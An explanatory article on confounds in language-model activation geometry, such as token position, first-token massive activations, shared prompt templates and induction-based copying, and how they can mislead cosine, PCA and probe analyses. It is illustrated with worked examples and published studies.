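# Token position, word frequency, sequence length and prompt format as confounds in language model activation geometry

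## What hidden-state geometry is, and how a measurement of it can mislead

A language model turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers, which it revises many times before predicting what comes next. Each list is a vector, a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers study how these points are arranged, such as whether they cluster, line up along a direction or trace a curve. This arrangement is the model's activation geometry, and many papers use it as evidence that a model represents truth, sentiment or some other concept.

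The vectors also vary with surface variables, which are properties of the text other than its meaning. A word's vector can depend on how many words come before it, how common the word is, how long the text is, and what fixed wording surrounds it. Any of these can produce a cluster or direction that seems to represent a concept.

### From text to vectors

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 is a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and researchers still use it because it is easy to inspect. Its smallest version has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

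*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as a running sum. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. The residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and its value at one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state, or activation. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information from one token's vector to another's. In GPT-type models, they move it only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token's hidden state can depend on the whole text, while the first token's can depend only on that token.

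All the layers add their output to one vector, so the effects of a token's position or a prompt's wording are mixed with the effects of meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that layers can write to separate subspaces, which then need not interfere. But a distance or angle computed on the whole vector includes all the subspaces at once.

A text of 30 tokens has 30 hidden states at each layer, but most analyses use a single vector for the whole text. The usual options are to take the last token's hidden state or to average over the tokens (mean pooling). Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, compared both with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each dimension, on sentences from company reports and news. No option was best throughout. Their best classifier for environmental content used the last token, and their best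 for social content used max pooling. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that averaging over the tokens of a model's response was the most robust option on data unlike the training data, and that a randomly chosen response token was about as robust as the last one. The choice also changes which surface variables matter, because the last token's position depends on the length of the text, while an average includes every comma and article.

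### Tools for measuring the vectors

Cosine similarity is the most common way to compare two hidden states. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. A representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) is a table of the dissimilarities, often one minus the cosine, between all pairs of items. For 20 prompts it has 190 distinct entries. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates two RDMs, for instance one from a model and one from human judgements.

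A raw cosine means little without a baseline, because hidden states tend to point in similar directions whatever the text (anisotropy). Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations*, found that random words from different sentences had an average cosine of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 and almost 1 in the last layer. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report the same tendency in newer models, with averages between 0.86 and 0.99 for random pairs. Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B both averaged 0.99. In those two models, two sentences about dogs with a cosine of 0.95 would be less similar, by this measure, than the average random pair.

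Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most and ranks them by how much variation each one captures. Researchers often plot the top two, but that plot can leave out important information. At some layers of Qwen3-8B, Holmström and colleagues found that two components held 98% of the variance, yet a classifier restricted to those two did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a token came from. A classifier restricted to the remaining components was right 96–99% of the time.

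A linear probe is a classifier or regression trained to predict a property from hidden states. It assigns a weight to each dimension, and its score is the weighted sum. Researchers often evaluate it by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation. A difference-of-means direction is the average hidden state of one group of prompts minus the average of another, so it requires no training. Many researchers also use it for steering, which means adding the direction to a running model's hidden states to change its output.

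### The inference and its weak premise

Most claims from activation geometry rest on an argument of this form, though papers seldom write it out:

1. The activations of group A differ from those of group B.
2. The groups differ in nothing else that moves activations, apart from the concept.
3. So the model represents the concept that separates A from B.

Cosine similarity or probe accuracy can usually show whether activations differ between groups of texts, but not whether the groups also differ in some other way, which depends on how the texts were chosen.

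A simple additive model makes the gap visible. Write each hidden state as a constant, plus an effect c of the concept, plus an effect s of the surface variables, plus a remainder e peculiar to the item. With bars for group averages, the difference of means is then

Δ = (c_A − c_B) + (s̄_A − s̄_B) + (ē_A − ē_B).

The researcher observes only Δ. Attributing it to the concept assumes that the surface term is zero or negligible, which is the premise that nothing else differs. A confound is a surface variable that makes this term large. To do so, it must both differ between the groups and change the activations. Length, for example, is not a confound if one group has longer texts but length does not affect the hidden states, or if length has a strong effect that is equal in both groups. Real networks are not additive, so the effect of length may depend on the concept, but the same two conditions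 apply.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a confound that is easy to miss. Suppose a researcher tests a probe for whether a model will answer correctly, using easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff and questions about events after it. Nearly all the correct answers then fall in the earlier period, so a probe that detects only "this question mentions 2025" will seem to detect correctness. To address this, the paper adds obscure questions from the earlier period that the model gets wrong. It also trains a second classifier on features of the question text alone, such as year, domain, length and keywords, and counts the hidden-state probe as evidence of something internal only to the extent that it outperforms that classifier.

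A probe can be highly accurate and still depend on a confound. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a probe that distinguished types of reasoning with 100% accuracy but fell to chance after regression removed the source of each item, the number of answer options and the length of the response. If each type of reasoning came from a single source, removing the source would also remove the type. The drop would then show that format and reasoning cannot be separated in these data, not that reasoning left no trace in the hidden states.

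A separate objection is that a pattern of activity may not represent the information a classifier can decode from it. Neuroscientists raised this first, in work that decodes what a person sees or does from brain scans. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, in *Decoding the Brain*, attack what they call the decoder's dictum, the rule that successful decoding is strong evidence of representation. They argue that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they use any combination of inputs that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses it too. For example, classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from a region called MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion at all. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) likewise treat "representation" as a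 claim about function, which needs more than a pattern that encodes the variable.

Part of this objection is weaker for transformers. The defence of the dictum relies on the idea that a linear classifier resembles the way neurons read one another, which is speculative for brains. Elhage and colleagues note that each transformer layer begins by applying a linear map to the residual stream (leaving aside a normalisation step), so linearly decodable information is at least available to later layers, though whether they use it remains open. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) give a reason for caution in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, which tests a continuous family of directions running from a discriminant, which adjusts for the spread within each group, to the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering worked best at or beyond the best probing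 directions, on the side of the difference of means. The direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was generally a poor guide to the one that best changed the output.

### Confounds, noise and information the model uses

Collecting more data of the same kind shrinks random noise, the term ē_A − ē_B in the sum above, but does not shrink a confound. Suppose each item's remainder has length 1 and the remainders are all perpendicular to one another. The average of n remainders has length 1/√n, so the averages of two groups of n items will differ by √(2/n) even if there is no systematic difference between the groups. This difference is 0.63 with five items per group and 0.06 with 500. If a difference in text length also shifts one group by 0.5, that shift stays the same at both sample sizes, but its p-value is smaller with 500 items.

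A model can also use a surface variable in its computation. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that linear regression on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last line break with an R² of 0.985. They averaged the hidden states for each of 150 character counts and ran PCA on the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages traced a twisting curve.

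A curve like this would be easy to misread in a study of another topic. Here, interventions made it evidence about how the model works. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace that holds the curve, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they substituted the average for a different character count, they changed whether the model broke the line.

A variable can therefore be a confound whether or not the model uses it. The model uses character count, for example, but the count would still confound a comparison of verse with prose because lines of verse are short. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) accordingly define a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target and is encoded in the data. Their example is a classifier that tells men's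 brain scans from women's. It may rely on local differences in anatomy, or only on intracranial volume, which is about 15% larger in men on average. A researcher studying brain size would want to keep the volume difference, while one studying local anatomy would want to remove it, hence their remark that "one researcher's signal is another researcher's confound". They add that someone who needs only accurate predictions can ignore confounds, provided the correlation with the target also holds in the population where the classifier will be used.

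### A worked example: 20 prompts about controversy

Chatbots tend to hedge on political topics. *Does GPT-2 Represent Controversy*, a 2026 post by an independent researcher on the forum LessWrong, describes a first test of whether this comes from later training on human feedback or whether a model without such training already sets these topics apart. The test used GPT-2, which has had no such training, and 20 prompts of the form "[Thing] is", such as "Socialism is" and "Cloning is". There were five prompts in each of four categories: politically controversial, morally controversial, neutral abstract and neutral concrete. The researcher computed the cosine between the last-token hidden states of every pair of prompts. All the cosines were so high that they separated the categories no better than the model's next-word predictions did.

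The fixed wording alone could produce this. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a template vector of length 10, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-specific vector of length 1, which is perpendicular to the template vector and to every other prompt-specific vector. The dot product of two such states is 10² = 100, because the other terms are zero. Each state has squared length 10² + 1² = 101, so every pair has cosine 100/101, or about 0.99. Even if the prompt-specific vectors were not perpendicular to each other, differences in meaning could barely change the cosine. It would be 1 if two prompt-specific vectors were identical, 0.995 if they had a cosine of 0.5 with each other, and 0.98 if they were exact opposites.

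*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) checks real activations for a dominant shared vector using the mean-norm ratio. This is the length of the average hidden state divided by the average length of the hidden states. It is near 0 when the vectors point in scattered directions and near 1 when they share one direction. For the 20 imaginary prompts, it is 0.995.

A shared vector like this hides differences but doesn't create them, so it is not a confound in the strict sense. It also cancels in a difference of means and in the straight-line distance between two states. In the imaginary case, it doesn't change the ranking of the cosines, because each cosine is (100 + d)/101, where d is the dot product of the two states' own parts. Holmström and colleagues found something similar in 21 real models. They measured how often a token's nearest neighbours come from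 other languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting the mean hidden state changed this score by only 0.003 on average.

In the GPT-2 experiment, subtracting the mean over the prompts revealed signs of grouping in layer 11, the last layer. The main division was between abstract or social things and concrete, physical ones, and controversy did not drive it. The researcher had suspected that the common "[Thing] is" structure caused the high cosines, and the arithmetic supports that as a possibility. But Ethayarajh found that random words in GPT-2's last layer have near-perfect cosines even without a shared template, which offers a rival explanation. Comparing the 190 cosines with those of unrelated text would have shown how much the template added.

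All 20 prompts have the same frame and end in the same word, so a difference in wording around the noun cannot explain the grouping. But the post acknowledges that the prompts mostly ranged from 3 to 5 tokens. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector for each position, so "is" in third place starts from a different vector than "is" in fifth. Suppose each prompt's own part consisted of a piece of length 0.6 that depends only on its token count and a piece of length 0.8 specific to the noun, again all perpendicular. After the template vector is removed, two prompts with equal token counts have a cosine of 0.36 and two with different counts have a cosine of 0. The similarity matrix would then show blocks, and if abstract nouns took more tokens than concrete ones, the blocks would look like a division between abstract and concrete. Word frequency could have the same effect. The post does not break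 token counts down by category, so token count and word frequency remain possible explanations alongside meaning.

The missing controversy axis is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a similarity matrix shows the largest differences and can hide smaller ones. Language identity, for example, was in the dimensions that PCA discarded. Training a probe for controversy on these prompts would not settle whether the axis exists, because 20 points in 768 dimensions can almost always be separated perfectly under any labels, even random ones. The post suggests that training on human feedback may create a controversy axis. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require a second model trained that way and more nouns, matched for token count and frequency, in several frames.

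## Token position

A token's hidden state depends on its position in the text, so token count remained a possible explanation for the grouping in the GPT-2 controversy test. Models differ in how position enters the hidden states and how much it changes them. In most models, the first token's hidden state has a far larger norm than the others.

### How position enters the hidden states

GPT-2 adds learned position vectors to the token embeddings before the first layer. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that these position vectors are almost perpendicular to the token embeddings, with a cosine of at most 0.15. The position vectors' lengths are fairly stable only after about the first 100 positions, and many test prompts are shorter than that.

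Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen, use rotary position encoding, which acts inside the attention heads and adds nothing to the hidden states. For each token, a head computes a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information moves between them. Rotary encoding turns each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Turning both by the same extra angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so position affects it only through the distance between the tokens. For example, if the query and key vectors were the same before being turned, the fifth and eighth tokens would have the same dot product as the 105th and 108th.

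Absolute position still affects activations through the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose the first token carries a distinctive vector and a head attends equally to every token it can reach. Because the head's attention weights must sum to 1, it adds 1/2 of that vector at the second token, 1/10 at the tenth and 1/100 at the hundredth, so the fraction reveals the position. The fraction falls by 0.4 between the second and tenth tokens but by less than 0.001 between the 100th and 110th.

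Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with no position encoding. These models performed almost as well as standard ones, and probes could read absolute position from their hidden states. The team conjectured that causal attention lets a model estimate how many tokens came before. This could not work without a causal mask, because a token that attends in both directions gets the same output however the other tokens are shuffled (*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, 2025). But the mask may be a weaker substitute for position encoding than Haviv and colleagues' result suggests. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), models with only a causal mask could learn to favour the beginning of a sequence but not its end, while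 models with added or rotary encoding could learn both.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much of the variation in attention scores absolute position explained after accounting for relative distance. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, all of which use rotary encoding. In the most affected head, absolute position explained 5% of the variation in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. In Llama the average was about the same for random tokens as for Wikipedia text, so the effect does not depend on meaning. The effect was concentrated in the first five tokens, fell to about a quarter of that level over the next seven and halved again by the 25th. Small experiments often use prompts of 3 to 20 tokens, where the effect is largest and changes fastest.

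Removing the mask reduced the effect in the first five positions by 80% in Qwen, 62% in Llama and 49% in Mistral. The paper attributes the remaining effect to position information already in the hidden states. This split is approximate because removing the mask from a trained model also changes everything else the model computes.

Encoders read in both directions, so they allow a comparison with models that use a causal mask. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) trained small encoders on the same data with different position encodings. The hidden states recorded the document's large-scale structure only weakly with rotary encoding, whereas adding position vectors made them record it well until the final layer, where they lost most of it.

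### Measuring the position effect

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separate position from content by averaging. They run many texts of equal length through a model and write the hidden state of text c at position t, for a given layer, as

h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t).

- μ is the average of all the hidden states.
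- pos(t) is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ.
- ctx(c) is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ.
- resid(c,t) is whatever is left, including most of what is specific to the token.

For example, one dimension of the hidden states might have the values 1 and 5 in text A and 3 and 11 in text B, where each text has two tokens. The overall average is 5. The averages at the two positions are 2 and 8, so the position terms are −3 and +3. The averages of the two texts are 3 and 7, so the context terms are −2 and +2. For the last token of text B, the first three terms add up to 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. The actual value is 11, so the residual is 1.

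Song and Zhong applied this to texts of 512 tokens, leaving out the first token. The table gives their results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, averaged over layers. The relative size is that of the position terms compared with the full hidden states (after subtracting μ), each measured along the direction in which it varies most. The overlap is the cosine between position and context terms, with a reported random baseline of about 0.1.

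| Model | Position encoding | Estimated dimensions of the position term | Relative size | Overlap with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | added vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | added vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM 560M | penalty on distance, inside attention | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The position term occupies about ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, but in GPT-2 it is very large. Its relative size stays above 0.97 from the embeddings through the eighth layer, then falls to 0.48 after the eleventh and 0.08 after the twelfth and last. A relative size near 1 means that the strongest direction of variation among the hidden states is almost entirely positional, so a PCA plot of running text from GPT-2's early or middle layers would mainly show position. The grouping in the controversy test appeared in the last layer, where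 position is a less likely explanation, though the test's prompts fell in the range where position changes hidden states fastest.

The position terms of neighbouring positions are also similar, so joining them in order gives a smooth curve, often a spiral. The curve hardly depends on content, since it also appeared when Song and Zhong fed BLOOM random tokens. A smooth path through a text's hidden states can therefore come from position alone, even though it might look like a developing line of thought. Smoothness seems to require training on language or code, because a small model trained only on addition problems had a jagged position term.

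The decomposition's average at position t includes anything the texts tend to share there, so if every text opened with a title, the early position terms would partly describe titles. Any effect of position that differs between words ends up in the residual, which Song and Zhong say is not negligible. Their conclusion that position and context are nearly perpendicular holds better for GPT-2 and BERT than for Llama 2, where the overlap was above the random baseline on all three datasets and reached 0.32 on Wikipedia text. Deleting the position directions in Llama 2 could therefore also delete some information about the topic.

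### Why the first token is different

Song and Zhong left out the first token because it distorted their plots. In many models, a few dimensions of its hidden state hold values orders of magnitude larger than normal, known as massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these arise in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1. The output of the attention heads is then a fixed matrix multiplied by the token's own normalised vector, and the matrix is the same for every text.
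2. In the early layers, these matrices turn almost any word's vector towards one particular direction.
3. An early feed-forward block, a part of the layer that processes each token separately, amplifies this direction. The block multiplies two linear readings of the vector. For a few output dimensions both readings measure nearly the same direction, so the output grows with the square of the vector's component along it. Tripling the component makes the output nine times larger.
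4. These few dimensions share the same trigger direction, so they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. Later layers add values to them that are a hundred to a thousand times smaller, so the spike persists until a layer near the end adds almost exactly the opposite values.

In Llama 2 7B the spike appears in the second of 32 layers and disappears in the 31st, while in Qwen3 8B it appears in the seventh of 36 layers and lasts almost to the end. It hardly depends on which token comes first. Sun and colleagues tested every token in the vocabulary in the first position in seven models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of them produced a spike, though the same tokens rarely produced one later in a text. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

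Full stops and line breaks can spike anywhere in a text for a similar reason. Their embeddings align with the scaling factors that the model applies before attention, which makes their normalised vectors unusually large. In many early heads, the delimiter then attends mostly to itself, whatever came before it. This leaves it nearly as isolated as a first token, so the same matrices turn it towards the same trigger direction.

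Delimiters may also have affected Song and Zhong's figures for Llama 2. On OpenWebText, the model's position term varied almost entirely along a single direction, and the term's relative size barely changed between the early and late layers. Spikes on delimiters near the start of each text would produce this pattern, but Song and Zhong did not test for them.

Tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which means that later tokens attend to them heavily even though the sinks carry little meaning. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists first tokens, strong delimiters and words with little meaning as the usual sinks in GPT-type models. In some models the first token is always a start token, a special marker that the tokeniser puts before the text. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues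 (2024) found that the start token's hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B had a far larger norm than those of other tokens from layer 1 to layer 30. They note that other tokens can take over its role when they come first.

Ruscio and colleagues found an exception in Llama 3.2 1B. When they replaced the start token with a random uncommon token, no head gave the first position more than 5% of its attention on average. When they moved the start token to position 8, the sink moved with it, but the ordinary word now in first place still drew up to 59%. The vocabulary test measured the size of activations in other, larger models, so these results do not contradict it. Sun and colleagues also showed that sinks and spikes can occur separately. In 7-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch, an extra normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the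 sinks almost unchanged. Researchers therefore need to check the norm of the first token's hidden state in the model they are using.

### What the first token does to PCA and cosine similarity

Suppose ordinary hidden states have length 10 and point in many different directions, while first-token states have an additional part of length 1,000 in one shared direction. If one state in every 1,000 comes from a first token, the variance along the shared direction is about 0.001 × 1,000² = 1,000, and the total variance in all other directions is about 100. The first principal component then accounts for about 91% of the variance, but it only separates first tokens from the rest.

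Two such first-token states have a cosine of 1,000,000/1,000,100, or 0.9999, even if the words are unrelated, while a first-token state and an ordinary one have a cosine near 0, even if the words are synonyms. Sun and colleagues observed the first effect in Llama 2 7B, where normalised tokens with spikes varied in direction before the amplifying block and had cosines close to 1 after it.

This matters most when researchers run each word through the model by itself. For example, a researcher might run 10 everyday words and 10 technical words through a model with no start token, and read the activation at each word's last token at a middle layer. Eight of the everyday words are single tokens, but only two of the technical words are. For these ten words, the last token is also the first token of the text, so it has the spike. The other ten words have more than one token, so their last tokens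 come later in the text and don't have the spike.

If the lengths are the same as before and the words' own parts are all perpendicular, meaning has no effect on the cosines. Two single-token words then have a cosine of 0.9999, and every other pair has a cosine of 0. The ten everyday words form 45 pairs, of which 28 consist of two single-token words, so their average cosine is 0.62. Only one of the 45 technical pairs consists of two single-token words, so the technical average is 0.02. The average between the groups is 0.16. These differences come only from how many words in each group are single tokens, but they could easily be misread as showing that everyday words form a tight cluster and technical words are scattered.

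The other tools give equally misleading results. The group averages differ by 800 − 200 = 600 along the spike direction, while the words' own parts contribute only about 4.5 to the difference. A classifier that checks for the spike labels 16 of the 20 words correctly. Testing it on held-out words would not expose the problem, because it would also do well on those as long as everyday words still tended to be single tokens.

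Whether this happens can depend on whether the tokeniser adds a start token by default. Ruscio and colleagues note that Llama's does and Qwen's does not. In Llama, the spike would fall on the start token, and the imaginary clusters would mostly disappear. A smaller position effect would remain, because longer words would still end at later positions. Averaging over a word's tokens does not solve the problem in Qwen, because the average includes the first token. Reading the last layer may help, since the spike has usually disappeared by then. The controversy test avoided this problem because all its prompts ended in "is", which was never the first token.

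The first token can also affect hidden states much later in the text. Ruscio and colleagues ran 300 prompts through Qwen2.5 3B that differed only in their first token. At position 64, that token's identity explained 91% of the variation in the main component of one head's output and 86% in another's. So if one group of prompts usually begins with "The" and another with "Why", their hidden states could differ dozens of tokens later for that reason alone.

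### Word position and positional features

Models may also represent positions that they have to compute, such as which word of the sentence a token belongs to. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda tested this in GPT-2 Small over a few hours. Each prompt had a fixed 19-token opening followed by seven random lowercase words of one to three tokens. Nanda trained a probe on the hidden state of each word's last token after layer 3 to predict the word's position, from first to seventh. The training and test prompts used different words.

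Token position alone gives much of the information needed to predict the word number, because the first word ends 1 to 3 tokens after the opening and the seventh ends 7 to 21 tokens after it. Nanda therefore compared words that ended at the same token position. The probe's predictions still tended towards the right word number, clearly for the early words and weakly for the later ones. The post gives no overall accuracy.

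Nanda points out a further confound, which is that GPT-2 marks the start of a word with a space. A word that ends two tokens after the opening is either the first word, made of two tokens, or the second word, after a first word of one token. Its last token begins with a space only in the second case, so a probe that detects only the space would get every such word right without counting words. Three tokens after the opening, a last token with a space could belong to the second or third word. As Nanda argues, the space alone therefore does not explain correct guesses for the words in the middle. The result suggests that GPT-2 tracks word number, but Nanda did not balance token position in the training data, vary the opening or test whether the model uses the information. If GPT-2 does track word number, prompts matched for token position can still differ in word position.

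Position also shows up in sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of directions, called features, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers often interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. At the input to GPT-2's first layer, though, they can check every token at every position, because each hidden state is just a token embedding plus a position vector. In one autoencoder with 24,576 features for this layer, about 50 features respond to position, and most of those respond to a range of neighbouring positions whatever the token.

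Position can also disturb the features that seem to represent meaning. This autoencoder was trained on texts of at most 128 tokens. At later positions, features for much earlier positions and for absent tokens become active. For example, a feature that normally responds to arrows such as "->" also responds to the word fragment "leep" late in a text. Interpreting the feature from long texts could therefore be misleading. The problem may be specific to models that add position vectors, because autoencoders for Pythia, which uses rotary encoding, do not seem to have it.

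### When position is what the model computes with

Position can also be the subject of a finding rather than a confound. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break along a curve in activation space, and they explain how the model produces and uses this curve.

The model starts computing the line's character count in the first layer, where several heads attend to the previous line break. Together, these heads roughly estimate the count by multiplying the number of tokens in the line by an average length of about four characters and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and their sum forms a curve. The outputs of five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and those of 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

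The model must then compare the count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve. Certain heads rotate one curve relative to the other, so that they attend most strongly to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the width. The curves make this possible, because if both numbers lay on straight lines through the origin, their dot product would grow with either number instead of peaking where they nearly match. A single head can respond the same way to 5 and 17 remaining characters, so several heads peak at different distances from the end of the line. In the model's late layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not, and this boundary predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

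This account also led to a successful prediction. Some of the counting heads respond to the characters "@@", which mark locations in records of code changes. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, which drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the strings that drew more attention away from the previous line break tended to lower the probability of a new one more.

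Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in open models. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested how often each model predicted the line breaks. GPT-2 models of every size got only 12–20% right. Pythia improved from 36% with 160 million parameters to 64% with 410 million, and the Gemma 2 models scored 71–78%. Because the 410-million-parameter Pythia did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matters more than size.

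The mean hidden states for each character count formed smooth curves in most models, and three principal components explained 94–98% of the variance. In GPT-2, three components explained 79%, and the curve was less regular. Linear probes predicted the count best at layers 3 to 6 in most models, with an R² of 0.87 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.85 for Qwen3 8B, 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for GPT-2.

The probe scores did not always match how well the models predicted line breaks. Pythia 160M had a slightly higher R² than Pythia 410M (0.74 against 0.72) but predicted far fewer line breaks. Gemma 3 4B reached an R² of only 0.49, although every Gemma 3 model in the test got at least 64% of the line breaks right. The curves in open models are also weaker evidence than the one in Claude because Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on them. Every line had the same maximum width, so the number of characters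 used and the number remaining added up to 150. A probe that predicts one therefore predicts the other equally well, and these data cannot show which a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues could tell them apart because they varied the width.

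## Neighbouring tokens and the order of the text

A token's hidden state depends on the tokens before it as well as on its position. If two words keep appearing side by side in a text, their hidden states can become similar for that reason alone. When Llama 3.1 8B processed a long list of words, its hidden states came to resemble a map of a grid that the text never described. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether the model inferred the grid or only passed information between neighbouring words.

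### A grid in the activations

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 by 4 grid. A random walk started at one word and repeatedly moved to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour. The prompt listed the words visited, up to about 1,400, and the model had to predict the next one. They call this task in-context graph tracing because the model must follow a graph (a set of points joined by edges) that it can learn only from the prompt. Accuracy is the total probability the model gives to the current word's neighbours.

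Park and colleagues drew the map from the hidden states after layer 26 of 32, which they averaged over each word's occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They ran PCA on these 16 averages, or class means. With enough context, the first two components reproduced the grid, with each word near its neighbours. Rings and hexagonal grids gave similar results, as did other Llama and Gemma models.

The team also computed the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between the class means of neighbouring words. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph, and that this lets it predict valid steps.

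They considered copying as a rival explanation. A model that could name a valid neighbour of any word it had seen once would have an expected accuracy of 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l after l tokens, where n is the number of words. For 25 words, that is 0.98 after 100 tokens. Llama's accuracy instead rose slowly and then steeply. It also did not fit a version of the copying model that had to see each word twice. This only rules out copying that is perfect after one or two sightings, because copying that improves gradually with repetition could produce a slower curve.

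The model could also score well on this task by copying from earlier in the prompt, so high accuracy cannot show that it knows the grid. The 4 by 4 grid has 24 edges, and the walk can cross each in two directions, so a walk of 1,400 steps makes each of the 48 possible moves about 29 times. By then, almost every correct answer has already appeared in the prompt right after an earlier occurrence of the current word.

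### Induction as an alternative explanation

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that a well-known copying mechanism explains both the accuracy and the map. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, had described the mechanism four years earlier. It combines two kinds of attention head:

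1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the hidden state of the next. After "apple bird", the hidden state of "bird" records that "apple" came before it.
2. When "apple" appears again, an induction head attends to earlier tokens that followed "apple". It finds "bird" and raises the probability of "bird" as the next word.

Late in a long walk, the induction heads attend to several words that have followed "apple". These words are all neighbours of "apple" on the grid, so the model can spread its probability over valid steps without representing the grid as a whole.

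Arditi tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by setting the output of chosen attention heads to zero (ablation). To choose the heads, Arditi ran the model on random sequences of 32 tokens, each repeated once, and ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the previous token or to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the PCA plot |
|---|---|---|
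| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still visible |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |
| 32 random other heads | about 0.85 | not reported |

Guessing among the 16 words would give an accuracy of about 0.19, because a word has three neighbours on average. Accuracy depended heavily on a few heads. Removing only the top four induction heads lowered it to about 0.60, and removing the top two previous-token heads lowered it below that. Accuracy still rose as the text got longer without the induction heads, but it levelled off without the previous-token heads.

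Removing the induction heads left the grid visible but cut accuracy by more than half, so the map alone is not enough for good predictions. The map could still be necessary, because removing the previous-token heads damaged both the map and the predictions.

Induction heads also matter in more complex tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic hierarchical sequences. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect on any of the models.

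### How neighbour mixing draws a map

Copying can also explain the picture. In a random walk, the previous token is always a grid neighbour of the current one, so a previous-token head adds something of a neighbour to each hidden state. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's hidden state then contains the word itself plus an average of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this by giving each of the 16 words a random vector e of 4,096 numbers and applying one round of neighbour mixing:

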